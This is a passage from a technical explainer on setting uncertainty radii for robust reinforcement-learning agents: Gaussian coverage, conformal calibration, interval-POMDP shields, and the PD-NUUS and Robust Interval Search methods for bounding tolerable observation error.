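A worst-case rule needs a set of limited size, but many sensors have no maximum error. Engineers usually describe sensor noise with the normal (Gaussian) distribution, which gives enormous errors a small probability. Everett and colleagues point out that an agent can be fully robust to such noise only if the radius is infinite. CARRL's lower bound is then minus infinity for every action whose bound depends on that input, so the agent can no longer use the rule to choose between those actions. The designer therefore has to accept some probability that the true state lies outside the set and calculate the radius from that probability.

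### The two-sigma rule

Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of two standard deviations (2σ), which should account for the worst case with 95 percent confidence. This is correct for one input, because a normally distributed error stays within two standard deviations in 95.4 percent of cases. With n uncertain inputs, all the errors have to stay within their limits at once, so the coverage is 0.954ⁿ if the errors are independent.

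Everett and colleagues' pedestrian task has two uncertain inputs, so a 2σ box would cover 91 percent of cases. Their results do not depend on the 2σ rule, because their experiments used uniform noise and simulated attackers, both of which have limits. The shortfall is larger for a robot like Hopper. If all 11 of its inputs are noisy, a 2σ box covers only 60 percent of cases.

To cover 95 percent of cases, a box must cover each of the n inputs with probability 0.95^(1/n). With 11 inputs that is 99.5 percent, which corresponds to ±2.83σ. For an L2 ball, the designer divides each error by its σ, squares the results and adds them up. The sum follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and the radius in units of σ is the square root of its 95th percentile. With 11 inputs, the percentile is 19.7 and the radius is 4.44σ.

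| Uncertain inputs | Coverage of a 2σ box | Box with 95% coverage | L2 ball with 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | ±1.96σ | 1.96σ |
| 2 | 91% | ±2.24σ | 2.45σ |
| 4 | 83% | ±2.49σ | 3.08σ |
| 11 | 60% | ±2.83σ | 4.44σ |
| 17 | 45% | ±2.97σ | 5.25σ |

The box and the ball in each row have the same coverage but different worst cases. With 11 inputs, the ball extends 4.44σ from the centre in every direction. The box extends only 2.83σ along each axis but 9.4σ to its corners, where all the errors are equally large. If an action's Q-value falls by 1 for each standard deviation of error in a single input, the dual-norm formula gives a worst-case drop of 2.83 with the box and 4.44 with the ball. If the Q-value falls by 1 per standard deviation in each of the 11 inputs, the worst-case drop is 31.1 with the box and 14.7 with the ball. The ball is therefore much less conservative at the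 same coverage for an action that depends on many inputs.

All these figures assume that σ is right. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026), an estimator reported a standard deviation with its estimates of an agent's position and velocity. The actual errors stayed within one standard deviation only 17 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the quantity and on how the agent had been trained, compared with 68 percent for a correctly estimated normal error. If those errors were normal and centred on zero, a 2σ range would cover a single input only 32 to 61 percent of the time. Estimating an agent's state from its actions is harder than reading a distance sensor, so the σ on a sensor's datasheet may be more reliable. But an estimation program's σ comes from its own model of the noise, and the designer should compare it with measured errors before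 using it.

### From one step to a whole episode

A set with 95 percent coverage misses the true state at one step in twenty on average. Everett and colleagues' cartpole episodes last up to 200 steps. Over 200 steps, the set misses ten times on average, and if errors at different steps are independent, the probability that it never misses is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The misses may do little harm if the agent can correct its course at the next step, but a guarantee for the whole episode needs a larger set.

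For 95 percent coverage over 200 independent steps, the radius has to be 3.66σ for one input and 4.23σ for each of 11 inputs. The increase is modest because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. Real sensors often produce more outliers than a normal distribution would, for example when a laser beam reflects off glass. A designer who uses 4.23σ is therefore relying on the distribution in a range where there is hardly any data to check it.

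Independence over time is also an assumption, and often a poor one. A camera mounted at a slight angle produces errors in the same direction all day, and an estimator that averages recent readings carries an error from one step to the next. In the extreme case, the error is drawn once per episode and stays constant. A set with 95 percent coverage per step then covers the true state throughout 95 percent of episodes and misses it at all 200 steps in the other 5 percent. Independent errors with the same per-step coverage would scatter the misses across episodes, so the designer cannot predict the pattern of misses from per-step coverage alone.

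A designer who knows nothing about the dependence between steps can use the union bound, under which the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. Dividing the permitted 5 percent by 200 steps leaves 0.025 percent per step, which again gives 3.66σ for one input. If the errors persist through an episode, 1.96σ is enough.

### Coverage is not belief

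Whatever the true state is, there is a 95 percent chance that the sensor will give a reading close enough for the set to contain that state. After a particular reading, the probability that the true state is in the set can differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on how common the possible states are.

Suppose 99.9 percent of the pedestrians in the robot's corridor wait at a door 1.7 metres from its path, and the rest wait at 2.0 metres. The sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. It reads 2.0, so the 2σ set runs from 1.8 to 2.2 metres. This reading is about 90 times as likely from a pedestrian at 2.0 metres as from one at 1.7, but pedestrians at 1.7 metres are 999 times as common. The probability that the pedestrian is at 1.7 metres, outside the set, is therefore 92 percent. The set still contains the true distance for 95 percent of all readings, because readings like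 this are rare.

An agent that knows how common each state is can use Bayes' rule to combine that knowledge with the reading. This gives a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A set with a fixed radius doesn't use this knowledge, so it is less informative, but it also doesn't rely on a guess about how common each state is, which could be wrong.

### Split conformal prediction

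Conformal prediction replaces the assumed distribution with a sample of actual errors. The simplest version is called split conformal prediction because it uses one part of the data to build the estimator and another to set the radius. The example below uses 100 runs and an accepted miss rate α of 5 percent.

1. Fix the estimator and the policy, then record 100 calibration runs in which a more accurate reference provides the true state. The designer must not have used any of these runs to tune the estimator.
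2. Give each run a score, a single number that says how wrong its observations were.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate the rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where K is the number of runs and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, so the rank is 96.
5. Use the 96th smallest score as the threshold.

The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling all 101 runs would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any place from 1st to 101st, so the probability that it is no larger than the threshold is at least 96/101, or 95.05 percent. Using the 95th smallest score as the threshold would guarantee only 94.1 percent. The errors may follow any distribution.

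With too few runs, the rank exceeds K and no finite threshold gives the required guarantee, so *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the threshold to infinity. A finite threshold requires at least 19 runs for a 5 percent miss rate and at least 999 for a 0.1 percent miss rate.

To get a radius vector, the designer starts with a rough scale dᵢ for each uncertain input, such as the σ from the datasheet. The score of a run is the largest value of |eᵢ| / dᵢ over all inputs and steps, and the radius for input i is the threshold times dᵢ. If the corridor robot's scales are 0.1 metres and 0.2 metres per second and the threshold is 2.6, the radii are 0.26 metres and 0.52 metres per second. If every σ in the datasheet is three times too small, the threshold is three times as large. If the scales are in the wrong proportion to each other, the box is wider than necessary for some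 inputs, but the coverage is still correct.

The 95 percent is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new runs. A designer normally has only one sample, and its errors may be unusually small. Binny and Dixit therefore use a guarantee for the sample in hand, which relies on the coverage of a threshold following a Beta distribution across samples. For the 96th smallest of 100 scores this is Beta(96, 5), provided the scores are continuous and independent. In one sample out of ten, the true coverage is below 92.2 percent, or below 94.1 percent with 1,000 runs. A designer who has 100 runs and wants at least 95 percent coverage in nine samples out of ten should take the 99th smallest score.

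### Scoring a whole run

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, applied this to a simulated vehicle that steers between round obstacles. The vehicle measures its position with an error of up to 0.1 in each direction and must estimate its velocity. Each run's score is the largest estimation error at any sampling time. With 500 runs and a 5 percent miss rate, the rank was 476 and the radius was 0.0742.

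The method treats each whole run as one data point, so errors within a run can depend on each other or on the vehicle's state in any way. The 5 percent is the share of runs in which the error exceeds the radius at any sampling time. A 95 percent guarantee per step would not limit that share to 5 percent. A designer who pooled 100 runs of 200 steps and treated them as 20,000 separate errors would get a per-step threshold at best. The effective sample size would also be much smaller than 20,000, because neighbouring errors are similar.

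The guarantee covers only the sampling times, and the error can grow between them, so Jahanshahi and Chen add a bound on how fast it grows. In their example the bound is 0.0146 per second, so the radius grows only from 0.0742 to 0.0745 over an interval of 0.02 seconds. In their tests, the vehicle avoided the obstacles in more than 95 percent of runs, which they attribute to other cautious assumptions in the controller. Their score does not scale the inputs, so position and velocity errors share one scalar radius.

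Jahanshahi and Chen also note that the guarantee holds on average over runs, but not for each state. If errors are large only in one dark corner of a building and few runs go there, most failures can occur in that corner.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A single radius for the whole run has to be large enough for the worst moment, so it is larger than necessary at other times. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces this excess by giving each region of the state space its own radius. It divides the 5 percent miss rate among the regions, so seven regions with equal shares get about 0.7 percent each. A run's score for a region is the largest error while the system was in that region, and split conformal prediction turns these scores into the region's radius. By the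 union bound, all the radii hold throughout a run with a probability of at least 95 percent. The bound is much less conservative here because it adds up the miss rates of a few regions instead of 200 steps.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from images, which they blurred, and its errors then varied strongly with position. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the radii and 2,000 for testing. The regions need separate runs because fitting their boundaries to the errors used to calculate the radii would make the radii too small.

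Geng and colleagues then calculated the range of positions the car could reach at each step given the error bounds, and added up the widths of these ranges over the 90 steps. The comparison method used bounds that vary with time instead of position, and the table shows its best result.

| Bounds | Total width of reachable positions | Test runs covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
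| Four regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Seven regions reduced the total width by 21 percent, but the bounds in two of them were far worse than the time-based bounds. Using more regions also requires more data. If a total error probability of 5 percent is split equally among seven regions, each region needs scores from at least 139 runs; with fewer, its radius is infinite. On a second task, a small racing car with a laser scanner, the gain in area was very small (2.456 against 2.469 square metres), although the verified distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres.

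A verification program can track the true state and look up the radius for that state. An agent in operation cannot observe the true state directly, so it has to build its set the same way as in the example of the camera whose error grew with distance.

The margin can also depend on features the robot observes. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to set a planned path's safety margin from 20 features, such as passage width and obstacle density, and then corrects that margin with conformal calibration. Using this method instead of a single conformal margin raised the success rate from 87.8 to 91.5 percent and reduced the extra path length from 12.2 to 4.5 percent. However, the calibration used individual waypoints, so the coverage does not apply to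 whole paths.

### When the calibration runs no longer apply

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes exchangeability informally as a distribution that stays the same across environments and over time. A dirty lens, a new building or a change of season can break it.

The agent's own policy is a less obvious cause. A designer might record calibration runs with an ordinary policy, calculate the radii and then switch on the worst-case rule. The robot now makes more detours, perhaps along a row of windows where glare doubles the camera's error. If the ordinary policy never went there, the calibration data don't include these larger errors, and more runs with that policy would not add them.

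Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a circular dependence. The radius determines the policy, the policy determines which states the system visits, and the errors in those states determine the radius. Their example concerns errors in a model of the system's motion, but the same dependence arises with observation errors. The controller has to keep x at or above 0. In its model, x changes at a rate equal to the control input u, but the actual rate is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. The calibration policy always applies a negative input, which increases x, so every calibration run is safe.

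Conformal prediction turns the model's errors in those runs into a radius r. The new controller allows for any model error up to r, so at x = 0 it applies an input of at least r to push x upwards. This input actually pushes x below 0. The model's error at that point is twice the input, so it is at least 2r. Increasing r doesn't fix this, because the controller then applies a larger input in the wrong direction.

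One remedy is to calibrate with the policy that will run. This takes several rounds because the radius changes the policy. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the radius settles, but in their example the repetition changed nothing because the control input does not affect the estimation error. Binny and Dixit do the same for a robot among other agents that react to it. They prove that the process settles if a change in the thresholds alters behaviour in a way that changes the next thresholds by a smaller amount. In the example of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the error at x = 0 is always at least twice the radius, so repeated calibration may not settle.

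Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit how much the error can increase with each policy update, and they enlarge the radius to cover that increase before deploying the new policy. The guarantee then holds during the intermediate rounds, but the method requires a bound on how strongly a change of policy affects the system's path.

Weighted conformal prediction keeps the old runs and gives more weight to those that the new policy would be more likely to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that these weights are hard to calculate, particularly when the data have many dimensions, and that this has limited the method's practical use. Weighting cannot help with states that are missing from the calibration data, because there are no runs to give more weight to. A later section covers adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold during operation, together with predictions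 of people's movements.

### Intervals for observation probabilities

Some agents receive a label instead of a measurement, and the label may be wrong. For example, an aircraft's camera software might report "left of the centreline". In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate Z(o | s), the probability that the software reports label o in true state s, and put an interval around each estimate. These intervals define the uncertainty set of an interval POMDP, a partially observable MDP with a range for each observation probability instead of a single value.

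The Clopper–Pearson method computes the intervals from counts. If the software gave the right label for 90 out of 100 test images of a state, the 95 percent interval for the probability of that label is 82 to 95 percent. If a certain label never appeared in the 100 images, the interval for its probability still extends to 3.6 percent. For all the intervals to be right at once with 95 percent confidence, the permitted 5 percent chance of error must be divided among them. With 16 states and 16 labels there are 256 intervals, and the upper limit for the label that never appeared rises to 8.8 percent.

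Changing the policy affects how often each state occurs, but not how often the software mislabels a given state. Intervals calculated with one policy therefore remain valid for another, whereas an ordinary conformal threshold might not. A state with few test images gets wide intervals, and one with none gets intervals from 0 to 1, so the agent is more cautious where data is scarce. The intervals remain valid across policies only if the states are defined finely enough. If one "state" covers a metre of runway, a new policy may keep the aircraft at the edge of it, where the software makes more mistakes. New weather or lighting can also change the probabilities, and the intervals then protect the agent only if they still contain the new values.

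The agent uses the intervals to keep a range of beliefs. In Scarbro and Mangal's example there are two states, and the agent's belief in state 1 is between 40 and 60 percent. It then receives a label whose probability is 70 to 90 percent in state 1 and 20 to 40 percent in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54 percent,

and the highest is 87 percent. If the belief had been 10 percent beforehand, the same label would have raised it only to between 16 and 33 percent.

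A shield, a program that blocks risky actions, then checks each action against the whole range. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the designer requires a 60 percent probability of safety, the shield blocks it, because the belief in state 1 may be as low as 54 percent.

Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with one that used a single estimate for each probability. Each shield ran at the safety threshold that gave it the fewest failures. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. Obstacle is a grid with 50 states but only three possible observations.

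| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | Single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The intervals reduced failures by ten percentage points in both tasks, but on Obstacle they also reduced successes, and most of the affected runs got stuck instead. Being stuck is acceptable for a robot that can stop and call for help, but not for one that has to keep moving.

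The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results because it multiplies the required probability across all the steps. At a threshold of 95 percent, a 20-step TaxiNet run is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of at least 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, while 66 percent of the test runs at that threshold avoided failure.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested a conformal shield on TaxiNet, with a different set of simulated camera errors. This shield used a set of possible states at each step and ignored earlier observations and how probable each state was. At its safest setting, it failed in 12.5 percent of runs, got stuck in 85.5 percent and ended safely in only 2 percent. The interval shield failed in 32 percent, got stuck in 46 percent and ended safely in 22 percent. The test kept the distribution of errors fixed, so it did not measure the interval method's main theoretical advantage, which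 is that it remains valid under a new policy.

Updating the range of beliefs requires solving many optimisation problems at every step. This was practical for TaxiNet and Obstacle, but not for a version of cartpole with 82 states or a refuelling task with 344. On cartpole the intervals would have helped little anyway, because the labels almost identified the state and every shield that could be used completed at least 97 percent of runs safely.

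## Setting radii by how much error the policy can bear

The test by Chen and colleagues showed that the same error can be harmless in one of Hopper's inputs and ruinous in another. They tried constant errors of four sizes in each of the robot's 11 inputs, with 20 episodes for each, so their results also show how large an error the controller can tolerate. The table gives the average reward for four of the inputs, compared with 3,548 without errors.

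| Constant error | Torso height | Torso angle | Vertical speed | Torso angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,581 | 3,435 | 3,476 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,035 | 3,396 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,968 | 1,627 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 995 | 415 |

A designer who accepts a loss of 10 percent needs a reward of at least 3,193. The largest errors in the table that allow this are 0.1 for height and vertical speed, 0.2 for angular velocity and 0.4 for the torso's angle. These values may be too large to use as radii, because the test changed one input at a time, always in the same direction. Errors in several inputs at once, or errors that change from step to step, could reduce the reward far more.

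### Actual and tolerated error

The error a policy can bear does not depend on how accurate the sensors are. Suppose the corridor robot drives straight on whenever it measures a gap of at least 1.1 metres. A collision needs a true gap of less than 0.5 metres, so the rule is safe as long as the measured gap is at most 0.6 metres too large. An error in the pedestrian's distance counts once and an error in speed counts twice, which gives the condition

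error in distance + 2 × error in speed ≤ 0.6.

A sensor accurate to 0.1 metres and 0.2 metres per second meets the condition, with a total of 0.5. If it measured position only to within 0.3 metres, it would fail the condition, and the designer would need to find a better sensor or make the rule more cautious.

A defender should still base the radii on the sensors' accuracy. If the radii were set to the errors the policy tolerates, the inputs it is most sensitive to would get the smallest radii. If the sensors for those inputs are inaccurate, a worst-case rule such as CARRL's would then not cover the errors that do the most harm.

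A perception contract accounts for both the actual perception error and the error the system can tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a mapping from each true state to a set of observations. The set must contain everything the real perception software outputs in that state, in the environments the contract covers, and the system must stay safe whichever observation from the set it receives. A contract therefore exists only if the tolerated error is at least as large as the actual error. Earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

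Another approach starts from a known error limit and checks whether the policy can bear it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the sensor, the state estimator and a fixed controller as a single system whose only outside inputs are estimation errors and physical disturbances. For every starting state, they calculate how close the worst errors within the limit can bring the system to a failure such as a collision. A designer could find the policy's tolerance by raising the limit until the check fails.

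Finding the full tolerance is much harder. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) defined it as the largest set of deviations, including sensor errors, under which a controller still meets a stated requirement. They considered this set intractable to compute, because it can have any shape and the controller is a black box, so they searched for small deviations that break the requirement. Each one found proves that the tolerance ends there or earlier, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such deviation exists. Two methods from 2026 make the problem manageable by fixing the shape of the set in advance.

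### The problem that PD-NUUS sets out to solve

Chen and colleagues call their method PD-NUUS, short for Performance-Degradation Non-Uniform Uncertainty Set. The set is a box around the true state s, with a radius rᵢ(s) for each input i:

B(s) = all observations ŝ with |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ rᵢ(s) for every i.

The radii can differ between states as well as between inputs, because a robot that is about to fall can bear less error than one standing firmly. The designer chooses β, the largest acceptable loss of expected discounted return. The method then looks for the radii with the largest sum, r₁(s) + r₂(s) + …, averaged over the states the policy visits without an attack. These radii must be small enough that no attacker who stays inside the boxes can reduce the return by more than β.

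The total radius is a convenient objective, but it doesn't reflect which errors are likely. In the corridor, the box with the largest total that satisfies the condition has a radius of 0.6 metres for distance and 0 for speed. That box is useless for a robot whose speed estimate is inaccurate, though other boxes would work. The total also depends on the units. Chen and colleagues' radii are probably in standard deviations of each input, because they built on the published code of earlier robust training methods, and Zhang and colleagues applied their radii to normalised states.

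To work with the constraint, Chen and colleagues use the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It relies on the advantage A(s, a), the Q-value of action a minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take in state s. If π is the policy, π_ν the same policy under attacker ν, and J the expected discounted return, then

J(π) − J(π_ν) = −1/(1 − γ) × average advantage under attack.

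The average is over the states the agent visits under attack and the actions it takes there. The total loss is the sum of many small losses from taking worse actions than usual. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so a tolerance of β = 20 allows an average loss of 0.2 per step.

The identity is exact, but the states visited under attack are unknown. Bad observations lead to bad actions, which can put the robot in positions it would otherwise rarely reach, such as leaning halfway over. To find out how often that happens, the designer would have to run new attacks for every candidate assignment of radii. Many training algorithms avoid a similar problem by changing the policy so little at each update that the visited states stay nearly the same. An attack can change the agent's behaviour a great deal, so the designer can't safely assume that the visited states will stay similar here.

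### From the problem to a formula

PD-NUUS averages over the states visited without an attack, which are easy to sample, and adds a penalty for the difference. The new constraint is

average of [loss of advantage + α × KL(π_ν, π)] ≤ (1 − γ)β for every attacker.

The KL divergence measures how much the false observation changes the action probabilities in a state. If they hardly change, the agent visits nearly the same states as before and the substitution does little harm. The constant α weights this change in the constraint, so a larger α generally leads to smaller radii.

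Chen and colleagues prove that, with this constraint, the loss can exceed β by at most

γ²G² / (2α(1 − γ)³),

where G is the largest absolute advantage. This bound has no practical value. With γ = 0.99, the α of 0.15 that they used for PPO on Hopper, and a G of only 1, it allows an excess of about 3.3 million. The agent's entire discounted return without an attack is 269. Any evidence that the method works must therefore come from experiments.

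The next step approximates the constraint near the true state. If δ is the vector of observation errors, the penalised loss in a state is roughly

½ δᵀHδ − gᵀδ.

The vector g contains the slope of the expected advantage with respect to each input. The matrix H contains the curvature, including the KL penalty's contribution, and its off-diagonal entries describe how errors in two inputs combine. Both depend on how strongly each input changes the agent's actions and on how much a changed action affects the advantage. Chen and colleagues estimate the second effect by training an extra neural network for the advantage alongside each policy, without altering how the policy learns.

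The worst error in a box is hard to find when the inputs interact. The method therefore replaces H with a diagonal matrix M. Each diagonal entry Mᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of H, plus a tiny constant. The penalised loss with M is never smaller than with H, and each input now contributes separately. The worst point is a corner of the box, and the constraint becomes

average of [½ΣMᵢrᵢ² + Σ|gᵢ|rᵢ] ≤ (1 − γ)β.

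If all the radii lie strictly between 0 and the maximum allowed, the best solution is

r = M⁻¹(κ1 − |g|), or rᵢ = (κ − |gᵢ|) / Mᵢ for each input,

where 1 is a vector of ones. An input gets a small radius if errors in it cause a loss immediately (large |gᵢ|) or if the loss grows quickly with the size of the error (large Mᵢ). The number κ is the same for every input and every state. Rearranging the formula gives Mᵢrᵢ + |gᵢ| = κ, so the last bit of radius costs the same everywhere. If it were cheaper for one input than for another, moving some radius to the cheaper one would increase the total.

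The tolerance β determines κ:

κ² = [2(1 − γ)β + average of Σgᵢ²/Mᵢ] / [average of Σ1/Mᵢ].

When the slopes are small, κ and the radii grow roughly with the square root of β. For PPO on Hopper, raising the tolerance eightfold, from β = 5 to β = 40, increased κ by a factor of 2.8, from 0.458 to 1.279.

### A case with two inputs

Suppose a policy controls one motor and has two inputs. To keep the calculation short, let every state have the same slopes and curvature:

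g = (0.4, −0.1) and H = [3.2, −0.8; −0.8, 0.2].

The rows of H give M₁ = 3.2 + 0.8 = 4 and M₂ = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. With γ = 0.99 and β = 20, the top of the formula for κ² is 0.4 + 0.16/4 + 0.01/1 = 0.45 and the bottom is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, so κ is 0.6. The radii are

r₁ = (0.6 − 0.4)/4 = 0.05 and r₂ = (0.6 − 0.1)/1 = 0.5.

The first input contributes 0.025 to the loss per step and the second 0.175, adding up to the full allowance of 0.2. But with the original H, the loss at the worst corner of the box is only 0.119. The box is smaller than it needs to be because the diagonal bound is calculated as if the two inputs' errors always reinforced each other as much as possible in the curvature term.

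The result is one of many tolerable boxes. A sensor with errors of up to 0.1 in both inputs is also tolerable, even though its first error is twice r₁, because its second is much smaller than r₂. The constraint gives ½(4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01) + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.075 per step, or a loss of 7.5 in discounted return, well below 20. A designer who knows the sensor's radii should therefore put them into the constraint instead of comparing them with r one by one.

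If |gᵢ| exceeds κ in some state, the formula gives a negative radius. Chen and colleagues raise any radius below 0.001 to 0.001 and cap all radii at 2.5. The formula assumes that no radius reaches the cap, so it becomes unreliable when many do.

### How well the tolerance predicted the loss

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They trained each with four algorithms: ordinary PPO; SA-PPO, which penalises changes in the action probabilities; ATLA-PPO, which trains the agent and a learned attacker in alternation; and WocaR-PPO, which trains for the worst case without running attacks. They used four random seeds for each combination.

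Four attackers then chose observations within the boxes. The first picked them at random, and the second (Critic) looked for the observation with the lowest value under the agent's value function. The third (MAD) looked for the one that changed the action probabilities most. The fourth (PA-AD) learned which harmful action to aim for and then searched for an observation that would produce it. The "worst loss" is the largest average loss that any of the four caused, and a stronger attacker might cause more.

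The HalfCheetah results show that a scalar radius is a poor guide to the damage. The last column comes from a test without the KL penalty, with PA-AD as the only attack.

| Training | Return without attack | Worst loss, L∞ radius 0.10 | Worst loss, β = 20 | Worst loss, β = 40 | Loss, β = 20, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 253.5 | 17.2 | 34.2 | 285.3 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 22.4 | 112.8 |
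| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 102.0 | 13.4 | 26.1 | 245.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 8.8 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 129.4 |

At an L∞ radius of 0.10, PPO loses more than half its return, while SA-PPO loses almost none. With PD-NUUS, the four agents' losses are much closer together and lie near or below β. Across all three robots, four algorithms and four values of β (5, 10, 20 and 40), the worst loss stayed within β in 77 percent of the 48 settings and within 1.25β in 85 percent.

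These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because a box that is far too small also passes the test. PPO on Hopper lost only 2.7 at β = 20, so the boxes were probably much smaller than the largest tolerable ones. The losses at β = 5 and β = 10 are also hard to distinguish from chance. PPO's return on HalfCheetah varied by ±57.5 even without an attack, and its worst loss fell from 12.3 at β = 5 to 3.9 at β = 10, even though the boxes were larger.

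The comparison also used the same scalar radii for every policy. A designer could attack each policy with several scalar radii and keep the largest one that reduces performance by less than β. This radius would also match the policy's tolerance, but it would not show which inputs are sensitive.

### Failures at large tolerances

Five of the twelve combinations of robot and algorithm exceeded the tolerance at β = 40. WocaR-PPO exceeded it slightly, losing 44.4 on HalfCheetah and 50.0 on Walker2d. The other three combinations lost around three times the tolerance: 127.7 for ATLA-PPO on Hopper, and 105.6 for PPO and 128.3 for SA-PPO on Walker2d. Both approximations become less accurate with larger boxes, because the quadratic formula is accurate only for small errors and larger errors take the robot further from the states used to calculate κ.

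Some failures depend on α, which Chen and colleagues set by hand for each robot and algorithm. Their values range from 0.0075 to 0.25. On Hopper at β = 40, they also tried others:

| Training | α | Radii at the cap of 2.5 | Loss under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 36.2% | 241.4 |
| PPO | 0.015 | 4.9% | 234.7 |
| PPO | 0.15 (chosen) | 0.1% | 21.0 |
| ATLA-PPO | 0.0075 (chosen) | 0.3% | 127.7 |
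| ATLA-PPO | 0.02 | 0.03% | 17.7 |
| WocaR-PPO | 0.15 | 4.0% | 189.0 |
| WocaR-PPO | 0.2 (chosen) | 1.1% | 21.7 |

For WocaR-PPO, raising α by a third cut the loss from almost five times β to about half of β. ATLA-PPO's large failure would have disappeared with α = 0.02. The share of radii at the cap is a useful warning sign, but it did not reveal that failure, because only 0.3 percent of the radii were at the cap. Without a penalty, the losses at β = 20 ranged from 55 to 285 across the three robots. A designer should therefore run attacks within the finished boxes before relying on β.

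Even a loss within β can be serious, because β is measured in discounted return. At γ = 0.99, the first 200 steps carry 87 percent of the total weight, so a robot that falls after step 200 loses little discounted return. SA-PPO on Hopper met the tolerance at β = 40. PA-AD reduced the policy's discounted return by 12 percent but its undiscounted reward per episode by 63 percent, from 3,203 to 1,198. If a late fall matters as much as an early one, the designer needs a tolerance in undiscounted reward or in the number of falls, and PD-NUUS does not yet support either.

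The method also leaves out correlations between the errors in different inputs. The effect of using it in training is unknown, and the runs used to calculate κ may be unreliable early in training, when the policy is still poor. A deployed agent could not use the boxes because they depend on the true state.

### The largest tolerable change to an observation function

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, solve a similar problem, with a guarantee, for agents that receive labels instead of measurements. They start with a partially observable MDP with an observation function Z(o | a, s′), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. They then find how far these probabilities can be from the assumed ones before a fixed policy loses more than a chosen amount of value, Δ. The result is a single number δ,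 the largest change allowed in any probability. If δ is 0.1, a label with an assumed probability of 90 percent may have any probability from 80 to 100 percent. All the other probabilities may change at the same time, as long as each distribution still adds up to 1. A label that was impossible in the assumed model stays impossible.

Kraske and colleagues require the policy to have finite memory, represented as a set of nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the observation that follows determines the next node. They consider two kinds of attacker. A "sticky" attacker picks one wrong observation function and keeps it, like a miscalibrated sensor. A "non-sticky" attacker may choose different probabilities depending on what has happened so far. A non-sticky attacker can do everything a sticky one can, so the δ for it is never larger and is also safe against a sticky attacker.

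A planetary rover illustrates the difference. It measures the grain size and then the texture of sand in a corridor, and it can cross only if the sand is large and smooth or small and angular. If the sand is large and angular, the rover would get stuck, and it enters the corridor only when exactly one reading is wrong. A non-sticky attacker can exploit this by making the texture reading less accurate when the size reading was right and more accurate when the size reading was wrong. With δ = 0.1 and sensors that are normally 99 percent accurate, this attacker gets the rover stuck in 20.7 percent of such cases, compared with 19.6 percent for a sticky attacker. If a 10 percent loss of value is tolerable, δ can be at most 0.1006 against the non-sticky attacker and 0.1078 against the sticky one.

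#### The search

The algorithm, Robust Interval Search, relies on the fact that a larger δ only adds options for the attacker. If the policy loses too much at one δ, it also loses too much at every larger one. The search can therefore proceed by halving:

1. Calculate the policy's value with the assumed observation function.
2. Check δ = 1. If the loss is still at most Δ, return 1.
3. Otherwise, check the midpoint between the largest δ known to be tolerable (initially 0) and the smallest known to be too large (initially 1).
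4. Replace one of the two with the midpoint, depending on the result, and repeat until they are close enough. Return the lower one.

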